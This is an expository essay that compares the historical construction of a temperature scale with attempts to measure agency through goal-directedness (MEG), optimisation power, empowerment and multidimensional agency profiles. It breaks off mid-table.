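# Why agency may lack a single measurable quantity of the kind temperature is

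## How did temperature get one scale, and why might agency follow it?

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers apply the word to very different things. A thermostat keeps a room near 20 °C by switching a heater on and off. A bacterium swims toward sugar. A chess program picks moves that beat most human players. Most people would probably say the thermostat has the least agency of the three, but it is much less clear whether all three belong on a single scale. Such a scale would assign each system one number, so that we could say which of any two has more agency and, ideally, how much more.

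The history of temperature gives some reason to hope that agency can be measured on a single scale. People started with a vague sense of hot and cold and instruments that gave conflicting readings. They developed one scale on which all good thermometers give the same reading, without knowing at the start what temperature was. Some researchers hope to do the same for agency by building rough measures and refining them step by step. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on why the method worked for temperature and whether agency is the kind of thing it could work on.

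### What agency consists of

A standard definition goes back to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009). They went through more than half a dozen earlier definitions from robotics, AI and theoretical biology, and found a common core: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this they drew three conditions, which they called individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, split the last condition in two, and the result is a definition in four parts:

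1. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. It is the source of its own action. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not qualify, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird that flaps its wings does.
3. It has a goal, or some norm that regulates what it does.
4. It adapts, in the sense that its outputs depend on its inputs in a way that serves the goal.

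The second condition is harder to apply than the wrecking ball example makes it seem. Barandiaran and his co-authors considered a gliding bird, which is carried by the wind and uses almost no energy of its own. If acting means supplying the energy, the bird is hardly acting, yet it reaches its target by making small wing movements. They also considered the tremors of a Parkinson's patient, which start inside the body, though few people would call them something the patient does.

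A thermostat meets all four conditions on one natural interpretation. Its casing is the boundary, switching is the action, 20 °C is the goal, and the switching depends on the temperature reading. The original three conditions are stricter, because Barandiaran and colleagues required a system to define its own individuality. If an observer has to draw the line around the system, they argued, then the observer must already be an agent, and someone must account for the observer's boundary, and so on without end. A living cell escapes this regress because it makes and maintains its own membrane, but a thermostat seems not to, because it is one thing only in that a manufacturer put it in one box. So two versions of nominally the same definition classify the thermostat differently.

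Both versions also give a yes-or-no answer. Abel and colleagues noted this and allowed for a graded account, but a checklist does not provide one. Most attempts to measure agency as a number start from two other notions, drawn from decision theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and reward).

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a system uses to choose actions given what it observes. It is written π(a | o), the probability of action a after observation o. A new thermostat switches the heater on with probability 1 whenever it reads below 20 °C. A worn one might do so nine times in ten, which is also a policy.

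A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by a given goal. For chess it could be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. For the thermostat it could be minus the distance in degrees between the room and 20 °C, so that a room at 17 °C scores −3. Put the two together and one can compute how well a policy does on average, by weighting the utility of each outcome x by its probability under the policy:

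expected utility = Σ P(x | π) · U(x)

A thermostat that holds the room at 20 °C nine hours in ten and lets it fall to 17 °C in the tenth scores −0.3. A heater that is stuck and keeps the room at 25 °C scores −5. These scores rank the two devices correctly, but their unit is a degree of room temperature, while the chess program's unit is a point per game. There is no way yet to compare −0.3 degrees with 0.8 points per game, or to place the bacterium on the same scale as either.

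### A thermometer to check the thermometer

Early thermometry had a broadly similar problem, which the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructed in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman graduated his thermometers by his own standard, as quoted in NYU's lecture notes on the book. Readings from two makers' thermometers therefore couldn't be compared, even if both instruments were sound.

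The remedy was the fixed point, an event that always happens at the same temperature. Thermometer makers settled on the freezing and boiling of water, though boiling proved less steady than it sounds. They labelled these points 0 and 100 and divided the tube between them into a hundred equal steps.

These are equal steps of volume. They are equal steps of temperature only if the fluid expands evenly as it warms, and fluids differ in how they expand. The NYU notes reproduce Chang's figures for three thermometers in the same surroundings, all marked at the same two fixed points:

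| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The columns agree at the top and the bottom because the makers calibrated them to match there. In between, the alcohol (then called "spirit") thermometer lags behind the mercury one by up to six degrees, and the water thermometer has covered barely a quarter of its range when the mercury has covered half.

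To find out which fluid expands evenly, we could warm each one and plot its volume against its temperature, but measuring the temperature requires a thermometer, and therefore a fluid already known to expand evenly. Chang called this the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning that it concerns a law. We want to know a quantity X (temperature) that we can't observe directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y (volume), using a law X = f(Y). Testing the form of f would require independent values of both X and Y, but we need f precisely because we have no independent values of X.

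One could avoid the problem by arbitrarily defining temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads. Or one could say that each instrument measures its own quantity, so that there is no fact about whether mercury-temperature or alcohol-temperature is right. Anyone who thought temperature was a real property, with values that a thermometer could measure incorrectly, needed another solution.

In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer reads temperature correctly. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing point and water at the boiling point must mix to a temperature exactly halfway between the two. Other proportions would give other known temperatures to test thermometers against. On his scale, with 80 degrees between the fixed points, the halfway mixture should read 40.0. Mercury read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and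 water 19.2. Mercury came closest of the seven liquids in his table, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us this metal for making thermometers.

The argument assumes that the mixture comes out halfway, which is true only if each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat across the whole scale. De Luc had no independent evidence of that, and John Dalton denied it in 1808. Like many of his contemporaries, Dalton thought heat was a fluid, called caloric, and his version of the theory implied that De Luc's mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy had used a rival version in 1803 to argue that they were cooler. Choosing between thermometers therefore required the right theory of heat, but nobody could test a theory of heat without a thermometer.

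### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist who published his results in 1847, made progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type gave the same reading in the same situation, a property he called comparability. He did not try to show that any thermometer was correct. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath show different numbers, at least one is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true temperature.

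Mercury thermometers failed to provide a single temperature scale. Regnault built them from different kinds of glass, set them all to agree at 0 and 100, and heated them well past the boiling point of water. When an air thermometer read 250 °C, four of them read 253.00, 250.05, 251.85 and 251.44. At 350 °C, one made of crystal glass read 360.50 and one made of ordinary glass read 354.00. They disagreed because each kind of glass expanded differently, and the readings depended on the expansion of both the glass and the mercury.

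Regnault then did the same with air, filling two thermometers to different densities. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. He declared the air thermometer the only instrument he would trust above 100 °C.

This result does not prove that air expands evenly with temperature. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown air thermometers to be more consistent than their rivals, but there was always some further condition he could have varied and had not. Thermometers of one type can all agree with each other and still be wrong. The test also might not have produced a single winner, since two types might each have passed but contradicted each other, or every type might have failed. Regnault had some trouble of this sort even among gases, when a thermometer filled with a sulphur compound diverged from the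 air thermometer and read almost three degrees lower near 320 °C.

Chang admired how little Regnault's test assumed. De Luc had to assume that mixing conserves heat and that water takes up heat evenly, while Regnault assumed almost nothing about heat. He did need the general assumption that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation, which Chang named the principle of single value. Chang thought that neither logic nor experience could prove this principle, and that people refuse to count as real anything that violates it. The principle seems too obvious to state in thermometry, but it is much less obvious for agency, because several objections to an agency scale in effect deny that a system has just one amount of agency in a given situation.

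### Starting from a bad standard

Some of the air in Regnault's thermometer sat in thin connecting tubes, at a different temperature from the air in the bulb, and he had to correct for this. To do so, he measured the tubes' temperature with mercury thermometers, which his own data had discredited. Chang defended this, arguing that the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected the result, that mercury and air thermometers disagreed very little at such modest temperatures, and that the test was whether the final readings matched, however Regnault had arrived at them.

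Chang calls the general pattern epistemic iteration. Researchers start from an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. On this view, as Chang explained on The HPS Podcast, inquiry has no solid foundation to start from and does not need one.

The pattern is older than Regnault. People first judged temperature by touch. They accepted the thermoscope, an instrument that shows whether something is hotter or colder but has no numbered scale, because it rose in things that felt warm and fell in things that felt cold. But if someone moves one hand from ice water and the other from hot water into the same lukewarm basin, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, while the thermoscope stays at a single level. People sided with the thermoscope, and so came to use it to correct the sense of touch that had first given them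 reason to trust it.

When iteration goes well, successive or independent measures converge on one scale. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet wanted to find the temperature at which mercury freezes, which a mercury thermometer can't measure. He used a thermocouple, which turns heat at a junction of two metals into an electric current, after checking it against an air thermometer. It gave −40.5 °C, and according to the NYU notes, six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that. The expansion of a gas, the expansion of a liquid and an electric current are such different mechanisms that they would be unlikely to agree by accident. The accepted value today is about −38.8 °C, so Pouillet's instruments were closer to each other than to the correct value, but they were close enough for others to improve on.

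### Order, intervals and ratios

How much "one scale" means depends on what its numbers can be used for. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens devised the usual classification of scales, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* illustrates with temperature.

An ordinal scale gives only order. A thermoscope marked with arbitrary numbers would be ordinal. A reading of 7 would mean hotter than a reading of 5, but the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 6 to 7. Any other numbers that rise in the same order would carry the same information.

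Celsius is an interval scale, which means that differences are meaningful as well as order. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. Ratios change in the conversion because each scale's zero is a matter of choice. An object at 60 °C is therefore not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6.

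Kelvin's absolute scale is a ratio scale with a zero that isn't arbitrary. Objects at 60 and 30 degrees Celsius are at about 333 and 303 kelvins, so the hotter one's absolute temperature is about a tenth higher.

In *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, the philosopher Bradford Skow asks whether there is anything more to temperature than the ordering of things from colder to hotter. He concludes that there is, but that the only strong justification for saying so comes from statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of very many particles. Thermodynamics had earlier offered only weak reasons. If he is right, physicists used numbered thermometers long before they had good grounds for thinking that the distances between the numbers meant anything.

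Claims about agency also require different levels of measurement, though it is often unclear which. "The chess program has more agency than the thermostat" requires only an ordering. "This year's model gained as much agency over last year's as that one had gained over its predecessor" requires comparable intervals. "Twice as agentic" requires ratios and therefore a true zero, which a rock might have. Even an ordering is demanding, because for any two systems, including a bacterium and a chess program, one must have more agency than the other or they must have equal amounts.

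### Who wants to repeat the story

Chang's book has found readers among people who measure AI systems, because they talk about a model's "capability" or its "alignment" (roughly, how far its aims match those its makers intended) long before anyone has an agreed way to check a measure of either. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a reading group on the book there and has written about its lessons. On this researcher's reading, agreement between instruments matters because it is evidence of a common cause. Ice, fire, fever and a cake tin just out of the oven affect us and each other in related ways, which leads us to suspect a single quantity behind them all. The suspicion grows stronger when instruments that differ in design give the same answer. Their agreement isn't proof, since two distinct properties may happen to rise and fall together over the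 range that anyone has examined.

The same researcher doubts that AI capability will turn out like temperature. If one model is better at writing Python and another at translating Latin, which one is more capable depends on the tasks one cares about, and it is hard to see how to reduce that to one number. It is also unclear whether to measure the neural network alone or together with the surrounding software that makes it useful. And a capability score means little until someone has also measured how difficult the tasks are, a complication with no close counterpart in thermometry. Capability is not the same as agency, but the first two doubts apply to agency almost unchanged.

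The comparison comes up less often for agency itself, and in a looser form. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats agency as a property that can be measured and controlled separately from intelligence in agents built on large language models. The direct parallel with heat comes from an online exchange about whether agency is subjective. One contributor pointed out that people used to argue over whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid, even though heat was real all along. Disagreement about which systems are agents may likewise show only that nobody has defined the concept precisely yet. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from the disagreement alone that there is nothing to measure. But it does not show that agency is a single quantity, and the same contributor expected "agency" to split into several concepts. *We are confused about agency* compares agency to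 life instead, which also takes many forms and works by many mechanisms. Biologists have learned a great deal about life without ranking organisms by how much of it they have.

Barandiaran and colleagues offered their conditions for agency in the spirit of Chang's method, as a starting proposal that later experiments and models might force them to revise. Repeated revision led to a single scale for temperature, but it might not do so for agency, because agency seems to differ from temperature in four ways. Agency may be several attributes under one name, which need not rise and fall together. A system's score may change with how one describes the system, for instance with where one draws its boundary. The score may also depend on who is interpreting the system and what that person finds it useful to predict. Finally, two bodies in contact settle into thermal equilibrium, where they no longer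 exchange net heat, regardless of which thermometer anyone uses. No comparable process is known that would bring two agents to a common level and so relate the different measures of agency to one another.

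## How has agency been turned into a number?

Expected utility is measured in different units for different goals, such as degrees for a heater and points for a chess program, so it can't compare the two. Researchers looking for a common unit have mostly borrowed one from information theory, where units are based on probabilities. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning which of four equally likely things happened gives 2 bits, and learning which of eight happened gives 3. Researchers who use natural logarithms measure information in nats instead, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

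At least three measures built this way plausibly capture agency or a part of it. They can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, so it matters whether they are competing measures of one quantity or measures of different quantities.

### Predicting a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it acts at random. Most accounts treat goal-directedness as one component of agency.

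Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, moves left or right, and gets the cheese if it moves toward it.

To compute MEG, we first choose a decision variable and a target variable, and this choice greatly affects the score. Here the decision is the direction the mouse moves, and the target is whether it gets the cheese. We then propose a utility function for the target, say +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

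Next we need to know how something with that goal would behave. MacDermott and colleagues allowed for every level of competence, because if they had assumed perfect play, only perfect performers would count as goal-directed. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, they took the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy (a standard measure of unpredictability). Choosing this policy assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. In this example, each such policy heads for the cheese with some probability p, which is the same on both sides and can be anything from 0 to 1. In larger problems, these policies are models of noisy choice, in which the rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours the better actions.

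Finally, we check how well each of these policies predicts what the mouse really does, and keep the best score:

MEG = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(a | o) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here π is the actual policy and π′ ranges over the most random ones. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, a is the action it takes after observing o, and n is the number of actions available. The first logarithm is the usual score for a probabilistic prediction, which is 0 if the prediction gave the action probability 1 and falls without limit as that probability approaches 0. The second is the score of a guess that gives all n actions equal probability, and E_π averages the difference between the two scores over the system's actual behaviour.

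Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. The prediction p = 0.8 then scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50 on average. A blind guess between two directions scores log ½ = −0.69, so the prediction beats it by 0.19 nats. Other values of p do worse: p = 0.6 beats the blind guess by 0.10 and p = 0.9 by 0.15, while p = 1 scores minus infinity because it rules out a move that the mouse makes one time in five. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always heads for the cheese, p = 1 predicts perfectly, and MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

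Being predictable isn't enough for a high score. A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. No value of p predicts its moves better than a blind guess does, so its MEG with respect to the cheese is 0.

### What the score responds to

MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying the utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter whether we state the thermostat's goal in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A simpler approach, which puts the utility function straight into the formula for noisy choice, lacks this property, so the mouse seems more goal-directed if we count its cheese as 2 than if we count it as 1.

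They also proved that MEG is at least 0 and at most the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy that picks uniformly at random scores 0, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one. A third result is that MEG is 0 when the system's decisions have no causal effect on the utility, so a mouse can't be goal-directed toward tomorrow's weather.

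The constant in the rescaling result can be negative, which reverses the goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69 nats for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote. They wanted to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and a mouse is as unlikely to miss every time by accident as to succeed every time. They noted that one could add a minus sign to the score of any policy that does worse than chance, but they left it out for simplicity.

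The upper bound makes it awkward to compare systems, because it grows with the number of decisions. A thermostat that decides once a minute whether to heat can score up to 1 bit a minute, or 1,440 bits a day. A chess program that plays 40 moves, with about 30 legal choices each time, can score at most about 200 bits in a game, which the thermostat could exceed in under three and a half hours. Dividing by the number of decisions puts the chess program ahead, by at most 4.9 bits to 1, but then a system could lower its score by making extra trivial decisions. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. The thermostat's lead makes sense on that interpretation, since a longer record can contain more evidence, but it makes less sense if we want MEG to measure how much agency each device has.

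They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and its goal is the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the agent an extra square up. Each step earns +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They calculated one MEG score with this reward as the utility function. For another, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, as one would have to do for a system whose goal is unknown.

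In one experiment the agents took a random action some fixed fraction of the time and the best action otherwise. MEG generally fell as they acted at random more often, as one would want. At one random action in ten, it was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility function. At five in ten the figures were 0.20 and 2.9, and from seven in ten upward both were close to 0. The sizes of the differences are harder to interpret. A perfect agent scored 37.8 for the true reward in the other experiment, so if the two set-ups are comparable, acting at random a tenth of the time lowered an agent's score by more than nine-tenths. A possible reason is that serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones in the model of noisy choice, while these agents' random actions were as likely to take them toward the cliff as in any other direction.

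The other experiment kept the agents perfect and made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three and four. MEG for the true reward went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explained that doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at anything when many policies would do well, though the small rise at the end doesn't fit this. With the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like agents with a narrower, more difficult goal. In the four-square version, the same behaviour scores 18.9 or 35.4, depending on which goal we attribute to the agent.

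### How small a target

An older measure looks at the result and ignores the choices that led to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to count how many of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one that a system achieved, and to divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The smaller the share, the smaller the target that the system hit:

optimisation power = log₂ (1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

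Optimisation can be scored in bits by how unlikely an outcome at least as good would be if nothing were optimising. The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes by preference and a probability for each one without optimisation. An outcome in the best millionth scores about 20 bits. Suppose an unheated room could be at any whole number of degrees from 5 to 36, all equally likely. A thermostat that gets it to exactly 20 °C scores 5 bits, because only one of the 32 possible outcomes is that good. If the room is at 21 °C, three outcomes are at least as good (19, 20 and 21), and the score is 3.4 bits.

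Optimisation power depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so it too is unaffected by the units of utility, but it also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a chess game left to chance would be equally likely to end in a win, a draw or a loss. A program that always draws averages half a point a game and 0.58 bits of optimisation power. A program that wins 45% of its games and loses the rest averages 0.45 points but 0.71 bits, so it has more optimisation power despite its lower expected utility.

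Someone could also get a high score by choosing the goal after seeing the outcome. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have achieved 30 bits. Yudkowsky answered that we should suppose such a mind exists only if stating its goal and power makes our whole description of events shorter. With random flips it doesn't, because stating the goal takes as long as stating the sequence.

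Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the score depends more on the size of the space of outcomes than on anything the system does. One imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next flip. Even if the AI vaporises the coin and then harnesses a star to make sure the coin is gone, it scores only about 1 bit, because the coin would have landed tails half the time anyway. Another commenter compared two ways of producing 10 million binary digits. Making all the digits identical takes only a few lines of code and scores 9,999,999 bits, while making them into a pleasant song is much harder but scores lower, because there are many more pleasant songs than constant strings.

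Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see the short solution at once, and that a searcher who can only try strings and is told "yes" or "no" would find it the harder of the two. He wanted to separate the improbability of a result from the effort of getting it, and to use improbability to explain how impressive a result looks to us. This defends the measure only by leaving out effort, skill and difficulty, which are a large part of what people mean when they say a chess program does more than a thermostat.

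### Counting the futures within reach

The third measure does not depend on goals. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines empowerment as the most information an agent could send from its actuators, through the world, to its own sensors at some later time. If all the agent's actions lead to the same situation, its empowerment is zero. If it can bring about eight different situations and later tell them apart, its empowerment is 3 bits.

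In information theory this is the capacity of a channel:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The mutual information I(A; S′) between an action A and the later state S′ is the average number of bits of uncertainty about the action that observing the state removes. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, and empowerment is its largest value over all possible action frequencies. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes this maximum, the channel capacity, as in effect a count of the different next states that the available actions can produce.

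The frequencies in the formula needn't have anything to do with what the agent does. Klyubin and his co-authors compared the procedure to removing an agent's controller and studying the body that remains, an "empty shell". *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the appeal with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open and no plan to buy one, because it gives them an option. An agent with no specific task could likewise prefer situations with more options, and Klyubin and his co-authors suggested that such a preference might guide organisms when evolution has given them no more specific drive.

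Empowerment came with the most explicit claim to universality of the three measures. According to Salge and colleagues, the same formula covers the money in a person's bank account, the social rank of a chimpanzee and the sugar around a bacterium, and it still gives a comparable value if an agent's body changes completely. They thought it could in principle compare the average empowerment of different organisms. The scale has a natural zero, an agent with no influence on anything it can perceive, which they treated as equivalent to death. The person applying the measure still has to make some choices, such as how many steps ahead to look and, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes explicit, which parts of the later state count.

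### Two robots

A hypothetical robot, X, has four possible moves, each to a different open square next to it, and it picks one at random. Another robot, Y, is in a corridor where it can go only left or right, and it always heads for its charger.

X can bring about four distinguishable states, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its policy is uniformly random, so its MEG is 0 for every possible goal. Y can bring about two states, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but it always makes the one move that serves its goal, so its MEG is log 2, or 1 bit (0.69 nats). The two measures therefore rank X and Y in opposite orders.

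Empowerment may still be relevant to agency even though X isn't steering toward anything, because the definition of agency refers to a capacity, and a system may have capacities that it isn't using. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency for this reason. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and we would still say they had the capacity to win. MEG measures only what a policy does in the situations it actually meets. As MacDermott and colleagues pointed out, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they take different first moves that lead to different parts of the world.

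That still doesn't make empowerment a measure of agency. Without its controller, X is a body that could serve some goal if it had a different program. The poker player's skill, by contrast, belongs to the controller and doesn't depend on the cards she gets. Empowerment measures the options that a body and its surroundings provide, and MEG measures how consistently the controller uses its options for a goal, so neither measures quite the capacity in the definition.

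### Thermometers or a barometer?

When Regnault's contemporaries found that mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed, they had good reason to look for a correction, because both were meant to measure temperature. A barometer may also be a column of mercury in a glass tube, but nobody tries to correct it to agree with a thermometer, because it measures air pressure.

MEG and empowerment share a unit, but this is little evidence that they measure the same quantity. Engineers measure both energy and torque in newton-metres, and those are different quantities. The opposite rankings are better evidence that MEG and empowerment differ, but they aren't conclusive, because two thermometers can also rank temperatures in opposite orders. Water contracts as it warms from 0 °C to about 4 °C, so over that range the level in a water thermometer falls while the level in a mercury thermometer rises. We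 count this as a fault of water because mercury, alcohol and air thermometers all give the opposite order.

A more useful test is whether a single conversion connects the two readings. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44, whether they are in a bath, a cellar or a pan of soup, so one conversion table works everywhere. A related test is whether one reading can be changed while the other is held fixed. Warming a bath raises the readings of both thermometers in it, but carrying a barometer and a thermometer up a mountain at a constant temperature changes only the barometer's reading.

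The mouse example is simple enough to try both measures on. In the last row of this table, the floor is slippery and the mouse goes the wrong way one time in five. All scores are in bits, and optimisation power is averaged over many runs.

| Mouse | MEG | Optimisation power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads for it 8 times in 10 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 1 |
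| Moves at random | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always heads away from it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always heads for it, slippery floor | 1 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

Empowerment and MEG cannot be converted into each other. On a firm floor, the mouse's empowerment is 1 bit whatever it does, while its MEG ranges from 0 to 1 depending on its habits. Changing the floor changes empowerment but not MEG. The careless mouse, whose choices are noisy, has an MEG of 0.28 and an empowerment of 1 bit. The mouse on the slippery floor, where the noise is in the world, has an MEG of 1 and an empowerment of 0.28 bits. Both kinds of noise affect optimisation power, which is the same for these two mice because each gets the cheese eight times in ten.

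Klyubin and colleagues' measure and MEG seem to measure different quantities, as a thermometer and a barometer do. Klyubin and colleagues deliberately left the controller out of their measure, while MEG measures only the controller. The difference therefore follows from how the measures work and isn't a discovery about mice.

Agreement between measures of different design, across many kinds of system, would have suggested that agency is a single quantity. Pouillet found that kind of agreement for the freezing point of mercury. Nobody seems to have compared the three measures here in that way, but *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes a similar comparison. It compares empowerment with two other quantities as measures of how much power a person keeps when a robot is helping. Goal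 attainment combines the person's probabilities of achieving each goal on a list if they pursued it. Goal revelation is the number of bits an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens.

These quantities provably constrain each other. Goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, and high attainment guarantees a minimum of revelation. But the constraints work in only one direction, so high empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can achieve their goals. In one example, a person has three steps and four possible goals. If the robot lets the person flip seven switches that don't affect any of the goals, empowerment is 9 bits, but the person can't achieve anything they want. If the robot freezes the switches and lets the person pursue the goals, empowerment falls to 3.7 bits, but every goal is achievable.

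Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built that example to separate the measures, so they also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments. Chance agreement would be about 2%, so the two are clearly related, and the state with the most goal revelation usually ranked near the top for empowerment. The researchers concluded that the measures were "correlated but far from interchangeable". They added that the simulation favoured agreement, because every outcome in it was one of the person's goals and there were no useless switches to count. One would expect a correlation that depends on the surroundings in this way from two separate quantities, such as temperature and air pressure, which are also correlated in many climates.

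Physicists connected temperature with pressure through the gas laws, and a law connecting options with goal-directedness would be valuable even if they are two separate quantities. The inequalities that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved are a step toward such a law, but they don't involve MEG. MEG would need a separate result, and no simple one is available. Empowerment is an upper limit on MEG for a single decision in a world where each action leads to a different state, as with both robots. The limit fails on the slippery floor, where the mouse has a MEG of 1 bit and an empowerment of 0.28 bits.

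If options and goal-directedness are both ingredients of agency, a single score could combine them, but the ranking would depend on how. If we multiply the two numbers, Y beats X by 1 to 0, which fits the thought that options without a goal are worth nothing. If we add them, the robots tie at 2 bits each. Neither measure gives us a reason to prefer one rule to the other.

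## Is agency one attribute or several?

We could report options and goal-directedness as two separate numbers, so that we don't have to choose a rule for combining them. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung recommends something like this for agency in general. He describes a system by its agency profile, which lists its levels on several dimensions without combining them.

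### Profiles in place of scores

Dung uses five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. At a minimum, a system seeks certain states in many different situations and restores them after a disturbance, as even bacteria do. At a higher level it represents how good various outcomes would be and which actions lead to them, and chooses on that basis instead of repeating what worked before.
- Autonomy. The system starts acting without anyone setting it off. At a higher level, it has also learned how to behave and doesn't rely mainly on what a designer or evolution built in.
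- Efficacy. Its behaviour changes the world without another agent having to carry out the change.
- Planning. It makes decisions that depend on one another over time, and the further ahead it can plan, the higher it scores.
- Intentionality. It acts for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons and revise them.

He denies that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. On his account, "A has higher agency than B", taken literally, is true if A is at least equal to B on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system is higher on some dimension, we can only say which dimensions those are.

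This condition is hard to meet. A chess program is far ahead of a thermostat on planning, but the thermostat warms a real room without help, while the program only moves pieces on a virtual board, which is low efficacy by Dung's definitions. On a strict reading, then, neither has more agency than the other, although most people would probably say that the chess program does. The condition also gets harder to meet as dimensions are added. If levels on different dimensions were unrelated and there were no ties, one of two randomly chosen systems would be ahead on all four of four dimensions one time in eight, and on all five of five dimensions one time in sixteen.

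Dung notes a precedent in research on animal consciousness. In 2020 Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed describing each species by a profile with dimensions such as the richness of its perception and its sense of itself as distinct from the world. They thought no single scale could rank species as more or less conscious.

Dung uses profiles partly because they are more informative than a single verdict. That is true, but it doesn't count against a single quantity. An early chemist could have recorded how a bath felt, how fast it melted ice and how far it raised a column of alcohol, and all three would have depended on temperature. Dung's claim about independence matters more here. He thinks the other four dimensions all require some goal-directedness, but that a system could in principle be high on any of those four and low on the rest. A navigation app, for example,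 can plan a route of a thousand kilometres but can't travel it. Still, this shows only that the concepts are independent. Temperature and pressure are different concepts too, yet they rise together in a sealed gas. We would have to measure the dimensions of agency to find out whether they also rise together.

Dung also assumes that each of his dimensions is unified, but the kind of argument he uses against a single scale could be used against this assumption too. Autonomy, for instance, combines acting unprompted with having learned one's behaviour. A chatbot has learned almost everything it does but acts only when prompted, while an insect acts unprompted but its behaviour is mostly innate. Dung ranks the insect higher because he counts learning only as an addition to acting unprompted, but someone else might reasonably rank the chatbot higher.

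### Different lists

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and they adapted its levels from a standard classification of self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one simple goal to balancing many subgoals, and at the top to generating new goals. Generality runs from a single task to everything that humans can do cognitively. They rated four systems:

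| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
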